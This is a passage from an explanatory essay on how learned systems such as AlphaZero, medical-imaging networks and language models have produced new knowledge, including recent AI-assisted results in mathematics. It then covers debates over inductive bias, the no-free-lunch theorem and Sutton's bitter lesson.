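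The probes' accuracy also fell in later layers, typically from 70–85% near the input to 50–65% by layer 15 of 18. The paper calls these later representations "alien". The AlphaZero study had found a similar drop for some concepts but not for others, such as threats of checkmate. Because the probes compute weighted sums, a drop in accuracy doesn't show whether the network has lost a concept or now stores it differently.

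It is also unclear how much of this applies to AlphaZero. The network in the Chess960 study is a transformer with 270 million weights that plays without search and learned from Stockfish's evaluations instead of self-play. It plays ordinary chess at grandmaster level but Chess960 at closer to amateur level, so a large part of its skill clearly depends on familiar positions. AlphaZero's network learned from its own games, which were varied with random moves and added noise, and it might do better or worse on the same test.

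### What supplies the terms that Samuel had to write?

Samuel's program learned the coefficients in its weighted sum, but not the terms. The version of Stockfish that AlphaZero beat in 2017 still worked this way, with many more terms and a much better search.

The last step of AlphaGo Zero's calculation of v looks remarkably similar:

v = tanh(c₁t₁ + c₂t₂ + … + c₂₅₆t₂₅₆ + b),

where tanh is a function that squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. The difference is in the terms. Each t is the output of a unit in the network, and the network calculates it from the positions of the stones through dozens of layers of learned weights. At the start of training the weights are random, so the terms measure nothing useful. When v turns out to be wrong, training adjusts each coefficient c, as Samuel's program did, but backpropagation also lets it adjust every weight that went into each t.

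The errors in p also help shape the terms, because p and v share nearly all of the network's layers. Silver and colleagues found that their Go program was about 600 Elo points stronger with shared layers than with two separate networks. They attribute the gain partly to faster computation but mainly to the features having to serve both purposes.

Gradient descent produces the terms, and self-play supplies the training targets, which are the results of the games and the search's improved move probabilities. This avoids a limit of Samuel's program, which could not distinguish between positions that had the same values on all of his terms. AlphaGo Zero's network receives every stone on the board, so if two positions have the same values on its current terms but lead to different results, training can change the terms so that their values differ.

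A program can play strongly without learning its own features. Meep, an earlier chess program, used a weighted sum of hand-made features and learned the weights through self-play, starting from random values. According to Silver and colleagues, it beat international masters in 13 of 15 games. Learning the weights could therefore produce very strong play if people had already found good features for the game. AlphaZero's advantage is that its method also worked for shogi and Go without anyone having to find such features. Samuel had expected this kind of generality from neural networks.

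Learned terms are harder to interpret than hand-written ones because nobody wrote down what they mean. Samuel could see from his list that one term measured mobility and another control of the centre. McGrath and colleagues also tried to interpret AlphaZero's layers without a list of human concepts, by splitting each layer's activity into 36 recurring patterns. Some were easy to understand. One marked the squares that a player's pieces could reach diagonally, and another counted how many of the opponent's pieces could move to each square. Most of the patterns in the later layers, closest to the network's final judgement, remained unexplained.

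## Do learned systems find out things that no person knew?

Some of the unexplained patterns in AlphaZero's later layers might be chess ideas that no person has had. To establish this, researchers would have to show that an idea is correct, is new to experts, and came from the system rather than from the people using it.

It is easy to mistake a known result for a new one. According to the website Live in the Future, an OpenAI vice-president announced in October 2025 that the company's GPT-5 model had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs a database of Erdős's problems, pointed out that the model had only found solutions that other people had already published. The solutions may have been useful to anyone who had missed them, but they weren't new. It can be just as hard to decide who deserves credit for a discovery, as it was with AM, because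 Lenat picked out and named its discoveries himself.

### Chess ideas that grandmasters missed

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for chess ideas that AlphaZero uses and people don't. They started from AlphaZero's choices because probes can find only concepts that somebody has already defined.

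Researchers first checked whether AlphaZero's network was likely to contain knowledge that human players lacked. They ran positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games through the network, and counted the independent directions in which its activity varied. In layer 19, AlphaZero's games gave 8,269 directions and the human games 7,857. On the raw boards the numbers were almost equal (728 and 730), so the difference arose inside the network. The count is only a rough measure, because a direction need not correspond to anything useful.

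To find particular concepts, they collected positions where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, preferred different moves. For each one they ran the search and compared the line of play that AlphaZero preferred with lines that it had considered and rejected. They represented a concept as a list of weights v, one for each number in a layer's activity, and solved the following problem:

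make |v₁| + |v₂| + … as small as possible, subject to v·z⁺ ≥ v·z⁻ after every move.

Here z⁺ is the network's activity in the preferred line, z⁻ is its activity at the same point in the rejected line, and v·z is the weighted sum. Keeping the weights small pushes most of them to zero. (As written, a list of zeros would satisfy the inequality, so the calculation presumably also requires some minimum difference.)

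Suppose a layer has only three numbers. After two successive moves they are (3, 1, 2) and (4, 0, 2) in the preferred line, and (1, 1, 3) and (2, 2, 2) in the rejected one. If the minimum difference is 1, the solution is v = (0.5, 0, 0), which gives the preferred line scores of 1.5 and 2 and the rejected line scores of 0.5 and 1. The candidate concept is whatever the first number measures. The real layer has 16,384 numbers, but the problem is convex, so a solver cannot get stuck on an answer that is better than nearby answers but not the best overall.

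This method produces many candidates, and most are useless or already familiar. Schut and colleagues therefore tested whether they could teach each concept to an early, weaker version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating the concept. They trained the early version on some of these positions and tested it on others. As a control, they trained it on random positions from AlphaZero's games, which helped much less. This test eliminated 97.6% of the candidates.

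To test for novelty, they tried to rebuild each remaining concept from the main directions of activity in human games and from the same number of directions in AlphaZero's games. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's games always gave the closer match. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, so about 17 out of a thousand candidates would pass both filters.

Finally, four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, each tried to solve puzzles based on three or four concepts. They then studied the same puzzles alongside AlphaZero's preferred lines and tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were.

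| Grandmaster | Solved before study | Solved after study |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 25% to 47%. In one of the first puzzles, a grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural square that helps to control the centre. AlphaZero first moved it to g5, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn to h6, and then retreated it to e3. A few moves later, White can give up the queen for a knight and a bishop, a bad trade by the usual piece values. The sacrifice works because the pawn's advance has exposed Black's king, and without that advance White would be losing. Players have long known how to provoke weaknesses and sacrifice queens, but they would not normally combine the two in a position like this.

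The study had no control group of grandmasters who studied something else, though Schut and colleagues had controlled for this with the student networks. The grandmasters may have learned the concepts, or only that the answers to these puzzles tend to look odd. The team raises this possibility, but argues that players at this level routinely look for moves that aren't obvious. The numbers are also small. Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, fell for two and stayed the same for three. If rises and falls were equally likely, at least eight of the ten changes would be rises about 5% of the time.

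An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move, which is a reasonable standard because AlphaZero is much stronger than any person. The novelty filter is less convincing, because an idea can be missing from a sample of human games without being new to every player. The grandmasters' responses are better evidence of novelty, since they missed three quarters of the first set of puzzles and their comments on the moves included "something new" and "not natural". AlphaZero never saw a human game, so its ideas almost certainly didn't come from people, though the study doesn't separate what its network recognises at once from what its search works out. The study is good evidence that AlphaZero has ideas that the best players miss and can probably learn from, but weaker evidence that the 13 lists of weights correspond to what the grandmasters learned.

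### Sex in the retina and race in X-rays

With medical images, researchers can check a network's answers against patients' records. In 2018 Ryan Poplin and colleagues at Google trained networks to predict risk factors for heart disease from photographs of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, using data from about 284,000 patients. One of these factors was the patient's sex, which eye specialists could not see in such photographs. Given one photograph of a man's retina and one of a woman's, the network could tell which was which about 97% of the time.

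That result showed that retinal photographs contain information about sex, but not what the information is. In *Artificial Intelligence, Explainability, and the Scientific Method* (2023), Parsa Delavari, Gulcenur Ozturan and colleagues used a similar network to generate hypotheses. They looked at which parts of the photographs influenced it and listed 14 possible differences between male and female eyes. Nine held up in a second set of photographs, and five of those held up in a third. In male eyes, for example, the blood vessels were longer and had more branches, and the area around the optic nerve was darker. The team then taught these differences to 26 ophthalmologists, who had previously identified sex from the photographs no better than chance, and their accuracy rose substantially.

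This meets the standard for new knowledge fairly well, although people share the credit. They chose the question and supplied the labels. The network showed that there were differences and roughly where to look for them, and people then described and tested them.

The X-ray case is less complete. In 2022 Judy Gichoya and colleagues reported that networks could identify patients' self-reported race from chest X-rays, with scores of 0.91 to 0.99 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. Radiologists can't do this. Obvious explanations, such as differences in body mass or disease, accounted for little of the networks' success. The networks still succeeded on images filtered so heavily that people could no longer recognise them as X-rays.

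William Lotter found part of the explanation in 2024. Changing an X-ray's contrast settings, or how much of the body was in the frame, shifted the network's predictions about race. Some of what the networks detected may therefore be differences in how hospitals take and process X-rays rather than in patients' bodies. The pattern is real and surprised radiologists, but an accurate, useful description of it would have to separate the two. For now, the pattern is better evidence that networks can use information people miss than that they have discovered anything about anatomy.

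### Erdős's unit distance problem

Mathematics has a stricter standard of truth, since a correct proof settles whether a claim is true. OpenAI (2026) announced in May that one of its internal models had disproved a conjecture Erdős made in 1946. He asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Points spaced one unit apart in a row give n − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2n.

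Erdős improved on this by rescaling the grid. In a large grid, most points have 12 others at a distance of exactly 5. Four are in the same row or column, and the other eight are 3 steps away in one direction and 4 in the other, since 3² + 4² = 5². Shrinking the grid until 5 becomes 1 therefore gives about 6n unit pairs. For larger grids, choosing distances that occur in more ways raises the total to n^(1 + C/log log n), where C is a constant. This grows only slightly faster than n, because the extra term in the exponent shrinks towards zero. Erdős believed that no arrangement could do essentially better. The model proved that, for infinitely many values of n, some arrangements give at least n^(1 + δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed number above zero.

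A grid point (a, b) can stand for the number a + bi, where i is the square root of −1. These numbers are the simplest case of a large family of number systems. Erdős took larger and larger regions of this simplest system. The model instead kept the region's size fixed and used more and more complicated systems, which need more and more dimensions. It then projected the points onto the plane.

*Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) gives a checked and simplified version of the proof. Will Sawin, one of the nine co-authors, explains why people had probably missed it. The natural way to generalise Erdős's method is to choose one complicated system and take larger regions of it. This gives Erdős's bound again whichever system one chooses, so there is no sign that a sequence of systems would do better. According to Scientific American, even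 the few experts who looked for a counterexample were unlikely to follow such a tedious path without some hint of success.

The model's contribution is unusually clear. OpenAI's staff chose a collection of Erdős problems and gave them to a general-purpose model, with no added system for searching through proof strategies. Alon and colleagues report that the model generated the mathematics in one attempt, and that people then improved the presentation with the help of Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant. The model still did a good deal of searching, but within its own reasoning. Arul Shankar, another of the nine, says that it tried many ideas quickly, mostly in search of a counterexample, and became methodical once it reached the crucial idea.

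After the proof existed, the nine mathematicians found a simpler argument, and Sawin separately showed that δ can be 0.014. The original proof gave no explicit value. Melanie Matchett Wood, also one of the nine, warns that a success like this doesn't show how often AI systems claim proofs that turn out to be wrong. This proof is still new, but that error rate matters to anyone deciding how far to trust the next one.

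### The Jacobian conjecture

Two months later, an AI system helped to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture that anyone with school algebra can partly check. The conjecture is about polynomial maps, which turn a list of numbers into another list of the same length using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. It is that if such a map is locally reversible, so that two inputs very close together never give the same output, then two inputs far apart never do either.

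Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, sets out the counterexample in a blog post (Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*). It takes three numbers x, y and z to these three:

- (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- 2x − 3x²y − x³z

The point (0, 0, −1/4) gives (−1/4, 0, 0). At the point (1, −3/2, 13/2), xy is −3/2, and the three outputs are

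- −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4
- −3/2 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0
- 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0.

The two points give the same output, so the map isn't reversible. Its Jacobian determinant, which measures how the map stretches space around each point, is −2 everywhere. Since the determinant is never zero, the map is locally reversible. The conjecture is therefore false for three or more variables, though it is still open for two.

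Tao thinks it very unlikely that anyone could have found this counterexample by brute force. For a typical map of this size, a constant determinant requires 1,329 coefficients to vanish, while each of the three polynomials has only 120 coefficients to adjust. Mathematicians have since found a reason it works. Multiplying a linear expression by a quadratic one gives a cubic. A typical cubic has three linear factors, so three different pairs can produce it, but a small change to one pair can't turn that pair into another. The counterexample is a version of this multiplication, reduced to three variables. Tao still has no fully satisfying geometric explanation of why one of the steps works.

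The credit is harder to divide than in the unit distance case. Monash Lens' *'hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx'* reports that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, found the counterexample using the company's model Fable 5. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026), which checks the map with the proof software Isabelle, adds that the announcement credited Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and Fable with "work leading to the map". That phrase could mean anything from a useful suggestion to the whole derivation. The result is certainly true and new, but it is weaker evidence about what a model can do without expert guidance.

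### The exponent of matrix multiplication

Multiplying two n-by-n matrices, or tables of numbers, the way students learn takes about n³ multiplications. Volker Strassen found a faster method in 1969, and researchers have tried to lower the exponent ever since. According to Alman and Li (2026), before the AI results the best known method had an exponent of about 2.3713, nobody had proved that the best possible exponent was higher than 2, and many researchers conjectured that it was exactly 2. It can't be lower than 2, because the product has n² entries.

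In October 2026 OpenAI published a method for multiplying matrices with an exponent of 9/4, or 2.25. Soon afterwards, *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*, by the computer scientist Amir Shpilka (2026), explained the method. On 24 November OpenAI released a 111-page proof that no method can have a lower exponent. Doubling the dimensions of two very large matrices therefore multiplies the work by about 4.8, rather than the 4 that many had expected.

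*Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) describes the November result as machine-generated mathematics with a partly machine-checked proof. A proof checker confirms that each step follows from earlier ones. This can make a result much more trustworthy, but the checker doesn't supply the idea, so checking takes no credit away from the model that produced the proof.

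### Do these systems only recombine what people wrote?

Language models can do more than rearrange their training data, despite a common objection that they can't. For example, nobody had written down the map that refutes the Jacobian conjecture before a model found it. A stronger version of the objection accepts that the results are new but holds that all the important ideas in them came from people. A column for the Mathematical Association of America describes the unit distance result this way. According to the column, the model worked with known ideas and contributed the assumption that Erdős was wrong and the willingness to put in the effort.

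A central step in the proof resembles one that the number theorists Jordan Ellenberg and Akshay Venkatesh had used for another purpose, and other mathematicians had already built the sequences of number systems the proof needed. Wood believes that a similar group of experts would have found a counterexample if they had spent a similar amount of time looking for one.

Timothy Gowers, a mathematician at the Collège de France and Cambridge, makes the argument more precise. He suggests measuring the difficulty of a proof by the shortest series of hints that would let experts reconstruct it. For the unit distance problem, the hints would be to look for a counterexample, to generalise Erdős's grid, and to try number systems of increasing complexity. Someone without a hint that takes k bits to write down could try all 2ᵏ possibilities, which is about a thousand for 10 bits and about a billion for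 30. A machine that can make many attempts quickly and has an encyclopaedic knowledge of mathematics could therefore find many proofs that need only short hints, and still fail on those that need long ones. Gowers guesses that the unit distance proof needs fairly short hints. He says he was relieved to learn that the model had found a counterexample and not a proof of the conjecture, which he thought would have required a major new idea.

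However, this argument concerns how the model reached its result, and the result can be new knowledge even if it combines only old ideas. Most published mathematics combines known methods, and nobody concludes that the theorems were already known. Noga Alon, a leading researcher in the field, thinks it fair to say that every mathematician working in combinatorial geometry had thought about this problem. Jacob Tsimerman had briefly looked for a counterexample and failed. He had considered systems of increasing complexity, but says that this approach is intimidating and often doesn't work out. He adds that it is "always tempting" to call a finished proof obvious. Wood's thought experiment also gives the experts a large advantage, because in it they are told to look for a counterexample. She partly acknowledges this when she says that in reality they had no particular reason to look for one.

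The objection also seems to imply that a system trained on people's work can't do better than those people. Edwin Zhang and colleagues tested this in *Transcendence* (2024) by training a language model only on chess games between players rated no higher than 1,000. It played at a rating of about 1,500. Suppose 60% of weak players find the best move in some position, and the rest make various mistakes. A model that copies these frequencies will also go wrong 40% of the time, but it will be right every time if it always plays the most likely move. Following the majority removes many mistakes because different players make different ones. A model trained on games by players rated up to 1,500 did not outperform them in this way, perhaps because their play was less varied.

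This kind of transcendence is limited, because the best move was already the most popular one. Where most players make the same mistake, the model will make it too. Following majority opinion therefore can't explain the unit distance result, since most experts believed Erdős's conjecture, or the matrix multiplication result, since many expected an exponent of 2. The objection is even harder to apply to AlphaZero, which had no human games to recombine.

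Gowers did not expect the limit he described to last. He bet that AI systems would soon solve many problems that would be hard to dismiss as easier than they had looked. His measure is informal, so nobody can say how many hints the matrix multiplication proof would need. But the second half of that proof isn't a counterexample, the kind of result that had reassured him in May. A counterexample can be found by trying constructions until one works, whereas a proof that no method beats 9/4 has to rule out every possible method, including those nobody has thought of.

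## What do the programmers still put in?

AlphaZero learned without human games, and nobody told OpenAI's model that Erdős was wrong about unit distances. Both systems still depended on many decisions people made before training began. Some such dependence is unavoidable, because examples alone can't determine what a learner should conclude about cases outside them.

### Why examples are never enough

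Suppose a courier firm wants to predict which parcels will arrive late. It records three yes/no facts about each parcel: whether it is going abroad, whether it is heavy, and whether the sender posted it on a Friday. That makes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 kinds of parcel, and the firm has handled six of them. Every parcel that went abroad was late, and every other parcel was on time. The two kinds it hasn't handled are heavy parcels posted on a Friday, one going abroad and one staying in the country.

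The foreign parcel and the domestic one could each be late or on time, and all four possible outcomes fit the six known kinds equally well. The obvious prediction is that the foreign parcel will be late and the domestic one on time, but both could be late if, for example, all heavy Friday parcels wait until Monday for a bigger van. The table compares the obvious prediction with its opposite.

| Foreign parcel | Domestic parcel | Obvious prediction | Opposite prediction |
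|---|---|---|---|
| Late | Late | 1 of 2 right | 1 of 2 right |
| Late | On time | 2 of 2 right | 0 of 2 right |
| On time | Late | 0 of 2 right | 2 of 2 right |
| On time | On time | 1 of 2 right | 1 of 2 right |

Both predictions are right half the time on average, as is any other, because whatever a learner predicts for a parcel is correct in exactly two of the four rows.

This is a small case of the no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert proved in 1996. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) explains that every learner is exactly 50% accurate on unseen cases when averaged over all possible ways of sorting the cases into two classes. Wolpert discusses an odd consequence in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020). Suppose one scientist tests several learning methods on examples held back from training and uses the method that does best, while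 another uses the one that does worst. Averaged over all possible problems, the second scientist does just as well as the first.

A learner can therefore beat chance only if it favours some generalisations over others that fit the same examples. Whatever makes it favour them is its inductive bias. In the parcel example, the bias is a preference for rules that mention only one fact. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) observes that people usually justify a bias by its earlier successes. But expecting those successes to continue is another induction, which needs its own bias.

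People sometimes overstate what the theorem shows. It averages equally over every possible labelling, and nearly all of these are as patternless as a series of coin tosses. With such a labelling, the known cases carry no information about the others, so nobody could learn anything from them. Most real problems do have patterns, so the theorem may not restrict machine learning much in practice.

The theorem also doesn't imply that designers need to know anything about the particular subject. Lattimore and Hutter (2011) argue in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* that, under assumptions they consider reasonable, a general preference for simple patterns is enough for good performance on every problem that has some structure. A network can also sometimes learn which structure matters. *The Geometry of Statistical Feature Learning in Mean-Field Langevin Dynamics* (2026)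 shows this mathematically for certain structured problems, while accepting that no method works on all problems. *Solomonoff induction* (2026), however, cautions that a preference for simplicity always involves a particular kind of simplicity and is still a restrictive assumption. The theorem therefore shows that a learner needs a bias, but not how specific the bias has to be or how much of it people have to supply.

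### Where people's knowledge gets in

In practice they supply quite a lot, and in several places:

- Architecture: a convolutional network slides the same filter over the whole picture, which assumes that an edge is an edge anywhere in it. A filter of 3 by 3 pixels needs nine weights. If each of the roughly 50,000 positions in a picture of 224 by 224 pixels had its own filter, there would be about 450,000 weights, and the network would have to learn about edges again in every corner.
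- Choice of data: the computer scientist Andrew Ng describes in *Large Language Models Are General — But Not That General* what a laboratory does to improve a language model in some niche of finance or healthcare. Researchers find or generate text on the subject, remove duplicates and low-quality passages, and paraphrase some of what remains.
- Labels: ImageNet's categories include more than a hundred breeds of dog, so a network trained on them needs features that separate one terrier from another. It wouldn't need them if people had labelled every breed "dog".
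- Image alterations: programmers often train networks on mirror images of photographs as well as the originals, because a mirrored cat is still a cat. They wouldn't do this with handwriting, where a mirrored b is a d.
- Reward: AlphaZero's programmers chose to reward wins. If they had rewarded losses instead, the same procedure would have taught it to lose.
- Game rules: AlphaZero's programmers wrote the code that determines which moves are legal, so the program didn't have to work out from experience how a bishop moves.
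- Search: they also wrote the procedure for exploring future moves, which accounted for much of AlphaGo Zero's strength.

These contributions vary in how specific they are to the task, from convolution, which applies to nearly any photograph, to the rules of chess, which apply to only one game.

### Was AlphaZero a blank slate?

DeepMind wrote that AlphaGo Zero started "tabula rasa", as a blank slate. Marcus (2018), in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, disputes this. He treats the abilities of a person or machine as a function of four things:

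cognition = f(a, r, k, e),

where a is the algorithms it starts with, r is the formats it uses to represent things, k is its initial knowledge and e is its experience. In a true blank slate, r and k would be zero and a would be close to it. He points out that AlphaGo Zero had a tree search (part of both a and r), convolution, and the board and rules. Its programmers also used the symmetry of the Go board in training, then left this out for chess. They had to know something about both games to make that choice.

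Marcus compares these programs with an earlier DeepMind system that learned to play Atari video games from the pixels, the score and a list of joystick movements. It had no rules, no tree search and no formats designed for a particular game, so it was much closer to a blank slate. He suspects that DeepMind tried it on Go, failed and didn't report it. He has no evidence for this, but it is reasonable to think that the Atari system would have done badly at Go and that the extra structure in the later programs helped.

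Some of Marcus's other arguments are weaker. He mentions that most of AlphaGo Zero's seventeen authors knew Go well and that one was a European champion, but its designers gave it no opening moves or principles of strategy. He also expected DeepMind to need a wider range of built-in machinery to handle both board games and Atari. DeepMind's later program MuZero used one method for Go, chess, shogi and 57 Atari games, and learned the model of each game that it used in its search. The tree search was still built in, so MuZero supports Marcus's argument about search but weakens his argument about rules.

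### The bitter lesson

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) thinks researchers should build in as little as possible. He is a founder of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. He concludes from 70 years of AI research that general methods that can use more and more computation, namely search and learning, have ultimately been the most effective "by a large margin".

Sutton's explanation is partly economic. During a typical research project, the available computation is roughly constant, so adding human knowledge is one of the few ways to improve a system. Over a slightly longer period, computation gets far cheaper, but by then the built-in knowledge has often made the system complicated and hard to scale up, and its designers are attached to it. He describes this happening in chess, Go, vision and speech recognition. In a 1970s speech recognition competition, some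 entrants used knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract, but statistical methods that did much more computation beat them.

Sutton also argues, independently of the price of computers, that the contents of minds are "tremendously, irredeemably complex", and that people should stop looking for simple ways to describe how minds represent space, objects or other agents. He thinks researchers should build in only the methods that can find and capture this complexity. Cyc, which he doesn't mention, is a good example of what he warns against. Its developers spent decades writing down common sense and kept finding exceptions.

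The history is fairly persuasive, but Sutton's essay is a page and a half of examples he chose himself. He also admits that modern vision networks keep "the notions of convolution and certain kinds of invariances", which are human ideas about pictures.

### Does the human work only move elsewhere?

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied a week later in *A Better Lesson*, which accuses Sutton of counting only one kind of human effort. People no longer write rules for recognising objects, but they design a network, choose how to train it, and assemble and label millions of pictures. Brooks calls it "sleight of hand" to say that the network succeeds without human effort. One of his examples is colour constancy, people's ability to see a surface as the same colour in different light. Convolutional networks of the time lacked it, and one mistook a stop sign with tape on it for a 45 mph speed limit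 sign. Brooks argues that no person would make that mistake, because stop signs are red. Engineers could build colour constancy into the network or collect enough labelled pictures to teach it, and Brooks thinks the second method builds in knowledge just as much as the first.

He also predicted that the cost of computation and slowing progress in chips would make Sutton's approach impractical. This prediction has held up poorly, since companies have trained far larger networks, some of which have solved famous open problems in mathematics.

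Vision research has also removed some of the built-in knowledge that Brooks thought indispensable. Vision transformers assume less about images than convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the picture in every layer. When Google researchers introduced vision transformers in 2020, the transformers did somewhat worse than convolutional networks after training on ImageNet alone, but better after training on about 300 million images, which people still had to collect. This is the pattern Sutton describes, in which a built-in assumption helps when data is scarce but matters less when there is plenty.

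In *Did We Just Replace the 'Knowledge Bottleneck' With a 'Data Bottleneck'?*, an essay on the website of the computing magazine Communications of the ACM, Walid Saba claims that avoiding the knowledge acquisition bottleneck has brought no net gain. He cites studies suggesting that data scientists spend almost 80% of their time preparing data. But that figure measures effort, not results. Although cleaning data may be tedious, it produced image classifiers that decades of interviewing experts would not have.

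### Combining rules and learning

People who accept Sutton's account of the past can still disagree about what to build next. Nielsen objects that "ultimately" could mean five years or a hundred, so researchers can't tell from the lesson whether to use human knowledge now. He also points out that nobody uses deep learning to make pocket calculators or operating systems. He finds better counterexamples in physics, quoting the physicist Kyle Cranmer, who says that some problems are nearly hopeless for ordinary deep learning but become feasible when researchers build in the symmetries of the physical laws. Danilo Rezende of DeepMind suggested to him that the bitter lesson applies more where human knowledge is weak or hard to express mathematically.

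Rezende's suggestion fits these cases well. Vision and speech depend on tacit knowledge, and hand-written systems did badly at both. The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati makes a similar distinction in his 2021 Communications of the ACM essay, *Polanyi's Revenge and AI's New Romance with Tacit Knowledge*. He agrees that it was fruitless to insist on explicit rules for recognising faces, but thinks it equally futile to ignore explicit knowledge that people already have. He compares this to a new employee who refuses to be told the company's procedures and tries to work them out by watching. He adds that a system that can't take advice is also harder to correct and question.

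Kambhampati's main example is a program that learned to solve Rubik's Cube from billions of examples. Its designers generated those examples by scrambling a solved cube with legal moves, and the program searched through legal moves to find solutions. Both steps used the puzzle's simple rules, so Kambhampati isn't quite fair in saying that the program learned from examples instead of accepting the rules. The program didn't use people's methods for solving the cube, which often take many more moves than necessary.

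Systems that combine rules with learning have been very successful. AlphaZero is one, as Marcus says. An interviewee in Communications of the ACM counts AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, as another. Work on AlphaFold led to a Nobel Prize. Its second version had a built-in guarantee that rotating a protein would not change the predicted shape. The designers of AlphaFold 3, from 2024, dropped this guarantee and trained the program on randomly rotated molecules instead. Sutton could rightly cite the change as another case of researchers removing structure from a network. Brooks could rightly reply that the same human knowledge had moved from the architecture into the training data.

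### Do language models fit the lesson?

Many people who build language models think Sutton's essay supports their work. Karpathy (2025) writes in *Animals vs Ghosts* that researchers routinely ask whether an idea is "bitter lesson pilled" enough, meaning whether it will benefit from more computation. Sutton is less sure that language models pass this test. In *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he said that they use massive computation but are also "a way of putting in lots of human knowledge". He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them, which would make language models another example of built-in human knowledge losing out. He and David Silver, who led the work on AlphaZero, had argued for such systems earlier that year in the essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (reported in The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents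 that learn by doing*).

Sutton repeated this in August 2026 on a Sequoia Capital podcast, *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, where he called language models both a positive and a negative example of his lesson. He was also more conciliatory about built-in knowledge than his reputation suggests, saying that prior knowledge and learning "should be friends" and have been enemies only in practice.

He was harsher about synthetic data (training material generated by a program), which he called "a big mistake". He argued that any simulation is tiny compared with the real world. Javed, his former student and co-founder, asked who would produce the synthetic data if all the engineers at the AI companies went on holiday. To teach a drone to navigate by echoes like a bat, for instance, experts would first have to work out what data it needed. Brooks made a similar argument against Sutton in 2019, but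 Sutton's side now uses it against language models.

The Next Web's report on the podcast gives some evidence against Sutton's objection. Models can deteriorate when synthetic data replaces human text, but researchers did not find this when they added synthetic data to the human text. Microsoft trained its Phi-4 model on about 400 billion synthetic tokens (words or fragments of words). Sutton's objection is weakest for mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers.

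Anna Rogers, who works on natural language processing, notes in *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs* (2026) that Sutton's essay was about the knowledge researchers build into their systems and left out the knowledge in the training data. Language models learn from text that people have to write, whereas a game program can generate unlimited games by itself. She concludes that scaling has made language models more dependent on human knowledge. Laboratories now select training text to improve scores on chosen tests. In her view, this replaces the older practice of writing hundreds of patterns by hand, with hundreds of sampled examples in place of each pattern. She thinks synthetic data can provide more examples of a format, such as summaries, but that the facts in them must still come from people.

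That last claim is too strong for mathematics, where models have already proved new results. It is more accurate for facts about the world, because a model can't work out what a town council decided last night, however much computation it uses.

Karpathy, an early researcher at OpenAI, accepts most of the criticism but still defends language models. He agrees that people are involved at every stage, from the text to the practice tasks that engineers select for reinforcement learning. But he doubts that anyone has a clean alternative. Go is a simple, closed world compared with reality, and animals don't start from nothing. A zebra can run after its mother within minutes of being born because evolution has shaped its brain. Engineers can't rerun evolution, so they use what Karpathy calls "our crappy evolution", training on internet text to get a usable starting point.

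In *Game over for pure LLMs*, Marcus was delighted that Sutton agreed with him about the problems with language models, but they still disagree about the remedy. Sutton would rely more on reinforcement learning, and Marcus on built-in constraints and systems that combine neural networks with explicit symbols.

Language models therefore fit the lesson very well if "human knowledge" means rules that researchers write, since nobody programmed their grammar, but not if it includes the text they learn from. Sutton's forecast that learning from experience will win is still open. He told Patel that in practice it "has always turned out to be bad" to start from human knowledge and add scalable methods later. But the language models that now solve research problems in mathematics were trained in roughly this way, first on text and then with reinforcement learning. Sutton also described the lesson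 as an observation about one period of 70 years, which need not hold for the next 70.

### Stating a conclusion and shaping a learner

Samuel's slogan that nothing comes out which has not been put in doesn't distinguish, among these contributions, between stating a conclusion and shaping the learner that reaches it. The haematologist who wrote the rule about G6PD deficiency stated a conclusion, and the expert system could only apply it. Someone who chooses convolution shapes the learner. The same layout can learn to recognise dogs or tumours, so the information that distinguishes them has to come from the examples. AlphaZero's settings were nearly identical for chess, shogi and Go, so they can't have contained its chess openings. The rules of chess do determine which moves are best, but people have known the rules for centuries without knowing the best moves.

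Shaping a learner can take a lot of skill. Sutton told Patel that gradient descent finds a solution to the problems a network has seen, but that nothing in it makes the network generalise well to new ones. When a network generalises well, he said, "The researchers did it", by trying different designs until one worked. He probably understates what training contributes, but if he is even partly right, people supply much of the inductive bias. They can do this without knowing the answers, or even why a design works.

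This is also why the data bottleneck is easier to manage than the knowledge bottleneck. Anyone who can recognise a dog can label a photograph "dog", so people can put tacit knowledge into a system through labels and text without having to state it.

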